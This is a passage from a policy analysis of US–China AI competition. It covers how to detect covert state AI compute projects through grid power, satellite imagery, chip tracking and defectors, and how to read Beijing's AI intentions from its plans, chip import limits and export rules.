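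Software problems have already stopped at least one project. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. CANN, the software for programming Huawei's chips, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA, which nearly every AI researcher has used. CANN may improve quickly, since Chinese laboratories that can't buy enough Nvidia chips have a strong incentive to report its faults and help fix them. An assessor who keeps using the table's 70% figure for another two years could therefore underestimate how much computing power China can use, even if China gets no more chips.

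Companies must divide the remaining chips between serving users and research. A company with a popular chatbot needs chips to answer questions all day, and would lose customers if it diverted them to a three-month training run. The government could order companies to do so anyway, and might if it cared more about one military or scientific model than about chatbots. But it could only combine chips that are compatible and close enough together. H20s serve users well but would add little to such a run, and Nvidia and Huawei chips are very hard to combine in one. The government also couldn't use rented chips in Johor if their foreign owners refused.

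## Looking for hidden AI projects

A government that pooled its chips for one big model might want to keep it secret. A covert project is AI development that a state deliberately hides from outside observers. Analysts have to look for traces of the project itself, because they can't find it by subtracting the known data centres from the national total. The estimate of China's usable compute at the end of 2026 runs from 2.8 to 6.9 million H100e, which is too uncertain to reveal a hidden site with 100,000 H100e.

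### Power, cooling and construction

AI chips use a lot of electricity, day and night. Parshall (2026) calculated in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1 kilowatt, and that cooling adds roughly 60%. Sixteen H100s therefore need about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes, and 20,000 need 32 megawatts.

Utilities already find electrical loads as small as that of sixteen AI chips. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at some 4,000 sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the power that meters recorded further down the line. The difference showed roughly where power was being stolen, and BC Hydro cut the theft by over 80%.

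An American agency can't use Parshall's method in China, because Chinese grid companies own the meters. The method suits a government searching its own territory, or a treaty under which countries share their grid data. It also leaves out power that a site generates itself. An outsider can see power lines, substations and generators, but a metal smelter needs those too and also runs around the clock, so it can look like a data center.

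Time's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a report that proposed longer delivery times for generators and transformers from China as an indirect sign of a hidden AI project, because delays would suggest that China was keeping the equipment for its own facilities. But delivery times also lengthen whenever many companies build data centres at once, so a delay would be very weak evidence of a hidden project.

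Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, which large sites remove with outdoor equipment that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and the fans on each, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. It estimated the size of Huawei's Horinger site partly from such equipment.

This sign gets weaker as sites get smaller. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) found that a site with 10,000 H100e needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machines, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres, while a site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. The computer program they relied on to look for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

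Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that outsiders can still detect most sites of about 10,000 H100e if nobody is hiding them. If a state is hiding them, they did not rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they thought the largest would be hard to hide. They conceded that the 10,000 figure is based on one public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Construction gives analysts more time, since a large data centre takes many months to build, but they have to know where to look. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says its researchers find sites through news, satellite images and earlier research, then check permits and company disclosures. A secret site would have no press coverage or public permit, so Epoch's success with open sites is weak evidence that it could find a hidden one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with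 Satellite Imagery* likewise treats images as one of several checks. If a state reuses an old building, there may be little construction to see, and a new hall on a military base could have many uses.

### Chip purchases and the 5,000-chip argument

A hidden data centre also needs chips, servers and cooling equipment. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggested watching purchases of these. A large order from a buyer with no known data centre would be worth following up, though the buyer could be an intermediary for an ordinary company.

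Scher and Thiergart (2024) argued in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that verifiers should mainly track chips instead of searching for data centres. Their argument starts with distributed training, in which several sites train copies of the same model and exchange updates at intervals. A state that wanted to use 100,000 chips could put 5,000 in each of 20 places, and could afford to do so even if it made the training run 30% more expensive.

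Each site would need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the power demand of the computers at one Google data centre in Nebraska at 237 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart judged that a state could probably hide each cluster of 5,000 chips, "if they have the chips to begin with". Getting the chips is harder, because fewer than 20 factories in the world are needed to make them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory without having to visit the many sensitive data centres that contain no AI chips.

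They dismiss 6 megawatts as too small to reveal a site, while Parshall can detect 26 kilowatts. These claims are compatible because Parshall assumes that the searcher has data from inside the grid.

Hiding 20 clusters is also much harder than hiding one. If each had an independent 5% chance of being discovered in a given year, searchers would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one that year. The first discovery might lead them to the others through shared suppliers or staff.

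The bigger problem for Washington is that tracking chips requires inspectors in the factories, and it has none in Chinese factories. In the middle estimate for the end of 2026, smuggled and Chinese-made chips account for 2.9 million of China's 4.9 million H100 equivalents. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that smuggled chips may lack the formal records investigators need to trace them. Even good records often show who owns the chips but not where they are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a company, but its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of them.

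I therefore find Scher and Thiergart's argument convincing for a treaty with inspections but much weaker for one government watching another from outside. They recommended monitoring both chips and data centres in any case.

### Missing staff, intercepted messages and defectors

Barnett also points out that few researchers can advance the frontier of AI, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. The sign would be that well-known researchers stop publishing and speaking at conferences, much as American physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission during the Second World War.

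Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of a country's 300 leading researchers stop publishing in a normal year. Chance would usually put the number between 20 and 40. A secret project that recruited five of them wouldn't show up in the total, but one that recruited 40 would. The total would rise just as much if a large company stopped publishing for commercial reasons, so an analyst would have to check whether the missing researchers share a speciality and where they work now. A secret project may also need only a small team, as R1's 18 core contributors suggest.

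AI could shrink the team further, which would leave analysts less to learn from watching researchers. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that a few scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, which never leave the workplace and which a company can monitor completely. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, calls increasingly automated AI research "a potential source of major strategic surprise".

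Intercepted messages can reveal a project's purpose, its leaders and how well its model works, none of which appears in a photograph. But an agency that intercepts nothing may be listening in the wrong place, and a message it does intercept may have been planted to mislead it. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, predicts that AI will make technical collection cheap while flooding the world with disinformation and noise. It concludes that human sources will matter more.

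A defector can explain what a site is for, and the chance of getting one depends heavily on how many people know about the project. If each has a 0.1% chance of talking to a foreign government in a given year, a project with 500 people has a 39% chance of a leak that year and a project with 50 has a 5% chance. The 0.1% is invented too, and China's travel limits on AI staff probably lower the real figure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) rates whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as relatively ready to use, but their effectiveness as unclear. Defectors may also know only their own part of a project, or exaggerate to please their hosts.

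### How long a project could stay hidden

The published figures don't translate easily into a time to detection. Parshall aims to find a covert training run within two years, but that is a deadline for the searchers and not a forecast. It comes from a formula for the longest run worth starting, since a run that takes too long loses to a later one with better chips and methods:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

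The three terms are the yearly growth rates, in natural logarithms, of computing power per dollar, the efficiency of training methods, and spending. Parshall assumed that a treaty had slowed research, used rates of 6%, 50% and 3%, and got a T of about two years. He gives today's rates as 37% for computing power per dollar and a tripling for the efficiency of training methods. With those, T is under nine months even if spending doesn't grow, so searchers without a treaty would have less than half as long.

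*Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has the United States and China put their AI chips under joint inspection. The group estimated that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it started a year before the deal, according to a passage a reader quoted in the discussion of the plan. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reported that a project with a hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

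That decade is how long the project would need, not how long it would stay secret. Both figures assume competent American enforcement and inspections that don't exist today, so a state could probably hide more now. But "unambiguous" is a high bar, and American agencies might have strong suspicions much earlier. The AI Futures Project says its team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains very uncertain.

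An average detection rate can also mislead when some projects are easier to find than others. Suppose searchers find 40% of covert projects in the first year. If every project faced the same 40% chance of discovery each year, only 8% would stay hidden for five years. But if half the projects were careless, with a 70% chance of discovery each year, and half were careful, with a 10% chance, searchers would still find 40% in the first year, yet about 30% would stay hidden for five years.

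### What a failed search is worth

Finding nothing is evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose that analysts put the probability of a covert project at 10%. They have three channels, say satellite images, intercepts and human sources, and each would detect a real project 40% of the time. If the channels fail independently, all three miss a real project with a probability of 0.6³, or 21.6%. Assuming no false alarms, the probability of a project after finding nothing is

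0.10 × 0.216 / (0.10 × 0.216 + 0.90) = 2.3%

The channels probably don't fail independently, because a competent security service protects a project against all of them at once. In the table, each channel's detection rate stays at 40% and only the relationship between failures changes. The middle row uses the careless and careful projects from above, which each channel detects 70% and 10% of the time, respectively.

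| How the channels fail | Chance that all three miss a real project | Probability of a project after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 21.6% | 2.3% |
| Partly together | 37.8% | 4.0% |
| Always together | 60% | 6.3% |

If the channels fail independently, the judgement moves from "very unlikely" to "almost no chance" on the American intelligence directive's scale. It stays at "very unlikely" if they always fail together, because the second and third channels then add nothing.

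The middle row also does not separate careless projects from careful ones. The search lowers the probability of a careless project from 5% to 0.1%, but it lowers the probability of a careful project only from 5% to 3.9%. Governments worry most about careful projects.

Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification as largely independent. That is reasonable for a chip sensor and a whistleblower, but less so for whistleblowers, interviews and spies, which all depend on the loyalty of the same staff. The starting probability also matters. Even with independent channels, an analyst who started at 50% would still be at 18% after the same failed search.

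The 40% is invented, and a real agency should try to measure its own rate. It could give analysts images of a region with data centres the agency already knows about, without telling them where the sites are, and count how many they miss. This would underestimate how often analysts miss hidden sites, since nobody hid these ones, but it would be a better answer to Senator Banks's question about secret data centres than a list of indicators.

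### Models that companies keep to themselves

A well-known company with publicly known data centres can still withhold its best model. This is probably more likely than a secret facility because it is much easier: the company doesn't have to hide a building, smuggle chips or keep its staff out of public view. Developers already use new models internally before release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview for six weeks.

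*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives several reasons why companies might withhold models for longer. A model that speeds up AI research may be worth more to a company if used internally than if sold, and releasing it could alert competitors or help foreign spies decide what to steal. Governments might also demand secrecy. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines a future in which Beijing checks the cyber capabilities of new models before licensing their release.

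There are also good arguments that companies won't keep models back. They need revenue and investors, and both are easier to get with an impressive product. They may also need customers' use of a model to improve the next one, and employees talk. The essay describes a fully secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, as somewhat unlikely. But keeping a model back for a few months requires much less secrecy than that.

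Satellites are little help here, because a data centre looks the same whether its chips serve customers or run an internal model. An analyst could compare a company's compute with the amount its public products need and ask what the rest is used for. But ChinaTalk estimates that 10% to 30% of Chinese chips are in use, a range wide enough for a withheld model to go unnoticed. Better signs would be an unusually long wait between releases, or staff describing results that no released model can match.

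A secret facility would mean that the estimate of the rival's compute was wrong. A withheld model leaves that estimate intact but makes the tests of released models out of date. The correction is simple if analysts know how long each side waits:

gap between finished models = gap between released models + American delay − Chinese delay

If released Chinese models trail released American ones by five months, but American companies wait six weeks to release a finished model and Chinese companies wait four months, the real gap is two and a half months. The Chinese delay is the hardest of these numbers to observe, and it may depend more on what Beijing wants from the companies than on the companies themselves.

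## Judging what the rival's leaders want from AI

Chinese leaders can export a strong new AI model or keep it secret. Satellite images don't show which they intend, so analysts have to infer it from what the leaders say, fund and forbid.

Judging what a rival's leaders want from AI is harder than counting chips, partly because intentions can change quickly. Washington reversed its 2025 ban on H20 sales within about three months, so a Chinese analyst who read American intentions correctly in May would have been wrong by August. Leaders also hide what they want. A government that wanted AI for attacking power grids would tell foreigners it wanted AI for running factories, just as a government that did want it for factories would.

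People within a government also disagree. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes initiatives for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in one inland Chinese city, but a city's programme doesn't show that President Xi Jinping shares its aim. Xi may not have decided whether he wants AGI, in which case analysts are looking for an intention that doesn't exist yet.

Unlike American officials, who argue over AI in public hearings, Chinese officials do so in private, so scholars have to infer Beijing's intent from public messaging and successive changes to its rules, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out.

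### Whether outsiders can read intentions at all

The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), distinguished signals from indices. A signal, such as a diplomatic note, has meaning only by convention, and a dishonest government can send one as easily as an honest government. An index is behaviour that observers believe is tied to the state's real capabilities or aims, such as moving fuel and field hospitals to a border. But a state that learns which indices its rivals watch can stage them to mislead those rivals.

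In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argued that observers fit new information to what they already believe and see a rival's conduct as more centralised and better planned than it is. They also underestimate how much the rival is reacting to them. As a result, two frightened states can each take the other's precautions as proof of aggression.

Something like this may be happening with hacking. Chinese authorities are deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos model against Chinese interests, according to two sources in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, has said that China needs a Mythos of its own. If a Chinese company builds one, an American analyst who doesn't know about Beijing's fear will probably see the model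 only as a weapon, not as a response to that fear.

In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo used archival records to study which evidence governments use to assess their adversaries. Her cases were British assessments of Nazi Germany and the Carter and Reagan administrations' assessments of the Soviet Union. Leaders relied heavily on their personal impressions of the other side's leaders and on information that fit their existing views. Intelligence agencies relied on counting weapons, which they were good at.

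If her pattern holds for AI, presidents will trust their own impressions of Xi, and agencies will infer his aims from how many chips China has. An official who receives estimates of China's capability and intentions, both derived from the same chip count, will then mistake one piece of evidence for two that agree.

Sebastian Rosato argued in *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021) that great powers can almost never be confident that another power's intentions are benign. They can't see into its leaders' minds, its actions usually fit both a friendly and a hostile explanation, and a reading that is correct today may be wrong in five years.

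Rosato requires near certainty, but most decisions need less. An official choosing between two uses of a budget is better off knowing that one reading of a rival's intentions is 80% likely than that it is 50% likely. Rosato's point about the future is harder to answer, and a government should give its rival's current intentions less weight when planning for ten years than when planning for one.

### Ranking evidence by what it costs to fake

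James Fearon, another political scientist, gave the standard account of costly signals in a 1997 article. A leader can sink costs by spending money he can't recover, or tie his hands by making a commitment that will be damaging to break. A leader who doesn't mean what he signals is less likely to do either.

Actions that would set a government back in a race to AGI are better evidence of its intentions than its statements are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of governments racing to AGI would praise international cooperation, and so would 98% of the others. Praise should then barely change an analyst's estimate of whether a government is racing. But if only 10% of racing governments would stop their own laboratories from buying the best chips, compared with 50% of the others, then seeing a government do so should divide the odds that it is racing by five.

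| Evidence, cheapest to fake first | What a false version would cost | Common mistake in reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches | Almost nothing | Quoting the most alarming line |
| Plans | Some confusion among the state's own officials | Assuming that every listed goal has money behind it |
| Budgets | Money that other programmes lose | Confusing announced sums with spent ones |
| Appointments | A badly run programme | Reading a strategy into one person's career |
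| Allocation of scarce chips | Other users' lost work | Using the national total, which doesn't show who gets the chips |
| Rules that hurt the state's own companies | Lost sales, investment and speed | Assuming that leaders had only one motive |

Russia shows why speeches come first in the table. Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren in 2017 that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world", but nine years later Russia has no frontier model.

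Plans are somewhat better evidence, especially in China, because the leadership uses them to instruct a very large number of officials. A five-year plan written to mislead Washington would also mislead provincial officials. Leaders can still keep a sensitive aim out of a public plan, so a goal's presence is stronger evidence than its absence.

### China's plans and speeches

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan set a goal for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth over 1 trillion yuan. Xi now puts the "core smart economy industries" at 1 trillion yuan or more, so China may have met the industry target four years early, though the new category could be broader than the old one. The plan is good evidence that Chinese leaders wanted to lead in AI long before chatbots.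 But it predates large language models, so they can't have had today's race in mind.

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's group of about two dozen top leaders, held its second study session on AI, following one in 2018. Xinhua, the state news agency, published a summary, which Ben Murphy translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Xi Jinping told his colleagues to rely on China's own strength, focus on applications and concentrate on mastering "high-end microchips and foundational software". He also spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges".

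In *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a DigiChina forum run from Stanford, specialists disagreed about what the summary of Xi's message meant. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that China's leaders think they can win through AI adoption and aren't racing to "elusive" AGI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society read the summary as a reply to American chip controls and wrote, "game on for AI supremacy." Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, thought officials tacitly supported AGI as long as it was useful and reasonably safe.

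Translation also makes leaders' intentions harder to judge. In Murphy's translation, Xi wants to "win superiority" in AI, but the Chinese word, *youshi*, can also mean just an advantage. A reader looking for evidence of a race will find it more easily in "superiority" than in "advantage".

Helen Toner of Georgetown University noticed that there was no mention of language models, AGI or superintelligence in the session, even though it was devoted to AI. The guest lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was a computer-vision researcher of an older school. The omission is a little more telling than it looks, because the leaders knew the usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*. A Politburo meeting in April 2023 had called for attention to it.

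The State Council's "AI Plus" plan followed in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption, public services and government, and aims for adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) describes the plan as treating AI as a general-purpose technology for every sector. The Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao is less optimistic and has argued that productivity gains from AI remain concentrated in data centres and software, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

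AGI reappeared in March 2026 in China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. Officials are to "explore" its development, according to Triolo in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). In a LessWrong debate about the phrase, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one reader called it ambiguous because the Chinese can also mean general-purpose AI, and another pointed out that it takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. "Explore" is also a weak verb compared with the plan's language elsewhere. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute noted in the DigiChina forum that the drafters also wrote of storming "heavily fortified positions".

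Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the previous plan, from 2021. The increase shows that AI has become a much higher priority, but a word count can't show what the leaders want it for. An analyst in Beijing who counted words in American documents could be misled. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Mentions of "super intelligence" will rise sharply, and the analyst might report a crash programme to build it, even though the Pentagon's AI office has kept its old mission under the new name.

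Xi gave his fullest account of China's aims for AI to an international audience in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he called for open source, for AI as "a trusted tool for humanity" and for systems that stay under human control. He said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He promised developing countries 5,000 places on training and seminar programmes, and promised 30 of those countries access to a Chinese weather-warning system. He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, presumably a reference to American export controls.

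Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that Chinese officials were discussing whether to keep the country's best models from foreigners on national security grounds. An analyst who had only the speech would have missed these discussions. They don't prove that Xi was insincere about openness, since a leader can want to share most models and withhold a few.

### What Beijing has been willing to pay for

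China had directly invested over $6.1 billion in eight national computing clusters by mid-2024 and attracted another $28 billion for them, according to *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (2025). American companies spend far more. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 alone. The four American companies' planned spending averages about $160 billion each, or nine times Alibaba's yearly average.

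These sums don't show what Beijing wants. Stanford's AI Index cautions that reported private investment isn't directly comparable with state-backed finance, and *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) repeats the caution. Some of the Chinese money goes through bank loans and cheap computing. Chinese companies also can't buy enough good chips to spend as much as their American competitors, so lower spending could reflect either a lack of interest or a lack of chips.

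Chip allocation would be more revealing. The industry ministry put China's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026 (Xinhua, *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading*, 2026), up 37% from the official December figure. A government racing to AGI would probably take a large share of this capacity from other users and give it to one or two laboratories. No public evidence shows that China has done so. Loke observed in 2025 that the state had not put key resources behind "handpicked AGI champions". Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says the new plan aims to make better use of scattered, underused data centres by sharing them. Sharing helps many small users, but it can't turn distant sites into one big training cluster. The plan also includes "exploring" ultra-large clusters, and it will be worth watching who gets to use the first of them.

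Among the available evidence of what Beijing wants from AI, its limits on imported chips involved the greatest sacrifice. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Beijing restricted the imports, and in 2026 it reportedly made companies keep most of their H200s outside the mainland. Chinese laboratories were short of computing power both times. If Beijing put AGI above everything else, it would have let them import every chip on offer.

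Beijing's limits on buying American chips help to distinguish unwillingness from inability, because this time the chips were for sale. The motive is unclear, however. Officials may have wanted to guarantee Huawei a market, feared hidden tracking devices in the chips, or hoped to bargain for better ones. Dealers inside China can also legally sell smuggled Nvidia chips, and Chinese companies rent large numbers of them abroad. Beijing would have closed those routes too if self-reliance overrode every other aim.

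Officials have also ordered Meta to give up its purchase of Manus, an AI start-up, tightened the rules on overseas deals in June, and investigated other AI start-ups that had moved abroad. Together with the travel limits on researchers, these actions are good evidence that the leadership wants to keep AI technology and talent at home. They are weaker evidence of why, since a state would guard the same things whether it wanted to improve its factories, strengthen its military or build AGI.

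In October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. It would ban exports of one, used to generate malicious code, and require licences for others, such as AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. But Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the ministry's briefing lists generous exceptions. Open-source releases would get automatic licences, as would companies that run their own data centres abroad. Foreigners could still use restricted models through apps and websites. The rules would not cover technology already in the public domain, and the ministry said they targeted no particular country.

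From 16 October, exporters had to register certain transfers, while consultation on the final rules ran to 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. So far the rules have burdened the companies little. Beijing could later use them to restrict AI exports, but it has not yet done so.

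### The rival readings

The case that China is racing to AGI rests mostly on plans and what company founders say. In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argued that party leaders want both frontier breakthroughs and the spread of AI through the economy, and think each helps the other. Company leaders are often more direct. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai, on building a "brain", giving it hands and feet, and letting it learn from what it does in the world.

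A founder's ambition is not the same as the government's, though the government could adopt it if the founder succeeds. If this reading is right, we should expect Beijing to pool its chips, buy as many foreign chips as it can and hide its best work.

Some believe that Beijing mainly wants AI to be used widely across the economy, as Loke and The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues. They expect money and official attention to go to adoption, cheap models and access to computing for small firms. A ChinaTalk debate on whether China is "AGI-pilled", quoted in *Comprehensive up to date resources*, concluded that the sceptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy.

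Some evidence that both camps use supports neither. China is putting AI into robots on a large scale, and Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *China's Embodied AI*, found that it is doing so both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. A robot on a production line is therefore equally likely under either reading. An interview published by Harvard's Rajawali Institute includes the argument that diffusion, not AGI, is the "end game". That is a claim about what will decide the competition, and Chinese leaders might disagree.

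Another view is that AI serves China's larger aim of freeing itself from American technology. Triolo reads the Five-Year Plan as an attempt to build a whole domestic system of chips, software, data and applications under outside pressure. If he is right, Beijing can be expected to accept worse models for a few years in exchange for a stronger Huawei.

In a November 2026 report, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China called open-weight release a deliberate strategy to expand global dependence on Chinese technology. They compared it to Huawei's cheap network equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They cited a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". They also cited researchers at a state academy who described the approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem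 binding", and pointed to developers' heavy losses, state funding, and new licences that make some large users negotiate separate terms.

The State Council's instruction is the best of this evidence, though "international influence" could mean prestige or market share as easily as control. The academy's researchers show that somebody in the system sees the policy this way, but leaders may have adopted it for other reasons. One would expect losses followed by stricter terms from almost any technology start-up, including American ones. Stronger evidence would be a subsidy that depended on foreign adoption, or an official threat to cut off a country that relied on Chinese models.

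Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (Chan, March 2026) argues that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in the physical world, driven by both a chip shortage and official policy. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) likewise found a "messy and still-developing mix", in which AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley. The view that China has several aims is probably the most accurate. It is also the hardest to refute, because almost any action would be consistent with it. To use it, an official needs to know how Beijing ranks those aims, which shows only when two of them conflict.

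### Mirror-imaging

Mirror-imaging is the mistake of assuming that a rival thinks as you do. An essay in American Affairs observed that Americans tend to score the competition by frontier benchmarks, data centres and dates for AGI, and rarely by the categories that the Chinese emphasise. An analyst who works among people racing to AGI can easily assume that China is interested in open models and factory robots only because it can't win that race.

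Self-interest can reinforce the habit. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the idea of a contest with China took hold among American officials. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that calls the race largely a fiction and says many of its promoters stand to gain from investment and looser regulation. That is a reason to check the promoters' evidence, but it doesn't make them wrong. Chinese officials who deny there is a race also stand to gain, in their case from weaker export controls.

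The opposite mistake is to assume that Chinese leaders couldn't want what Americans want. Chorzempa found striking similarities between the Five-Year Plan and Trump's AI Action Plan. Both governments describe AI as crucial to strategic competition, want to speed it up, and favour open models. Triolo wrote in 2025 that Chinese leaders increasingly thought the United States meant to reach AGI first and use it to gain a decisive advantage. That belief might lead them to race for AGI even if they had never wanted it for its own sake.

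Overestimating or underestimating a rival's ambitions for AI can do serious harm. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a government which wrongly believes it is in an arms race may take risks that make a catastrophe more likely. If a government wrongly dismisses the possibility of a race, it may not discover its mistake until the rival has finished building its model.

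### Testing the readings against each other

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, popularised a method for comparing explanations called the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then judges how well each item fits each hypothesis and discards evidence that fits them all. The best hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it, because a determined analyst can find some evidence for any hypothesis.

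For the hypotheses to compete, each has to name the aim that Beijing would put first when it can't have everything:

| Evidence | Race to AGI | Wide economic use | Self-reliance in chips | Dependence abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi praises openness and human control | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Five-Year Plan mentions AI 52 times | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Dated targets for adoption, none for AGI | Conflicts | Fits | Neutral | Neutral |
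| Limits on buying Nvidia chips | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits | Neutral |
| Smuggled and rented Nvidia chips tolerated | Fits | Fits | Conflicts | Neutral |
| Automatic licences proposed for open releases | Conflicts | Neutral | Neutral | Fits |
| Talks on keeping the best models at home | Fits | Neutral | Neutral | Conflicts |

The speeches and the word count can be set aside, although most of the quotations in the public debate come from them. Of the remaining five items, three conflict with a race to AGI, and each of the other readings conflicts with one. No single aim explains everything, which supports Chan's view. The table also gives some idea of Beijing's priorities. Beijing has protected the home market for chips even though this has hurt its laboratories, but it has left them other ways to get computing power. It has so far preferred to spread AI models rather than hide them.

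The adoption targets and the open-release licences are only weak evidence against a race, because a government could leave an AGI target out of a public plan, and a country that trails the leader gives away less by publishing its methods. Without them, the race and self-reliance readings each conflict with one piece of evidence. The case against a race therefore depends heavily on the chip limits and on why Beijing imposed them. If the aim was to protect Huawei, the limits should tighten as Huawei's output grows. If it was to bargain, they should disappear after an American concession. If officials feared tracking devices, the limits should keep American chips out of sensitive networks whatever Huawei can make.

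The talks on restricting the best models are the weakest item, since reports of them rely on anonymous sources and the talks may lead to nothing. Without them, nothing in the table conflicts with the dependence reading. But only one item supports that reading, the exceptions in the country's rules, and a country that only wanted its companies to sell more abroad would have written the same exceptions.

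An analyst could write: "China's leaders are unlikely to be putting a race to AGI ahead of their other aims now. Our confidence is low because this judgement depends on one set of import limits whose motive we do not know." The analyst would need to revise that judgement quickly if Beijing lifted the limits without getting anything in return, gave a single laboratory the first ultra-large cluster, or stopped DeepSeek from publishing its next model.

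## Combining the evidence into one judgement

An official deciding on chip exports needs one answer but has four findings: a gap in test results, a count of researchers, a compute total and a judgement about Beijing's priorities. These findings support different conclusions. China has plenty of researchers, a share of the world's chips that is probably shrinking, and leaders who have limited imports their own laboratories wanted. Analysts can use a scorecard, a causal model or explicit probabilities to combine such findings.

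### Scorecards

A scorecard divides the competition into pillars and records a judgement of who leads in each. In *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), Recorded Future, a private intelligence company, compared funding, regulation, talent, adoption, model performance and compute. It found no pillar in which China clearly led, and judged China unlikely to "sustainably surpass" the United States by 2030. The company follows the word scale in Directive 203, so "unlikely" means a chance of 20–45%, though many readers probably took it to mean that China would not.

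A scorecard makes the analyst consider every pillar and lets a reader see which one to dispute. The verdict on a pillar can still depend on a definition, such as what counts as government spending. Recorded Future thought China's central government probably spent slightly less on AI than Washington did, but that all government-led funding in China probably exceeded American federal and state spending combined. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores countries' policies rather than their capabilities, but its rules would also suit capability assessments. It ties every score to the text that supports it, records what evidence is missing and states a cut-off date.

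Enough time has passed to check most of Recorded Future's forecasts:

| Forecast, May 2025 | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The gap may keep moving between three and six months in the short term | Too narrow: about 7.5 months for DeepSeek V3.2 in December 2025, about five for Kimi K3 in July 2026 |
| Chinese models may lead at times or in some sectors | Correct: Kimi K3 led in web design |
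| The compute gap will probably widen by 2030 | Correct so far |
| China is unlikely to surpass the United States sustainably by 2030 | Open, and "sustainably" has no definition |

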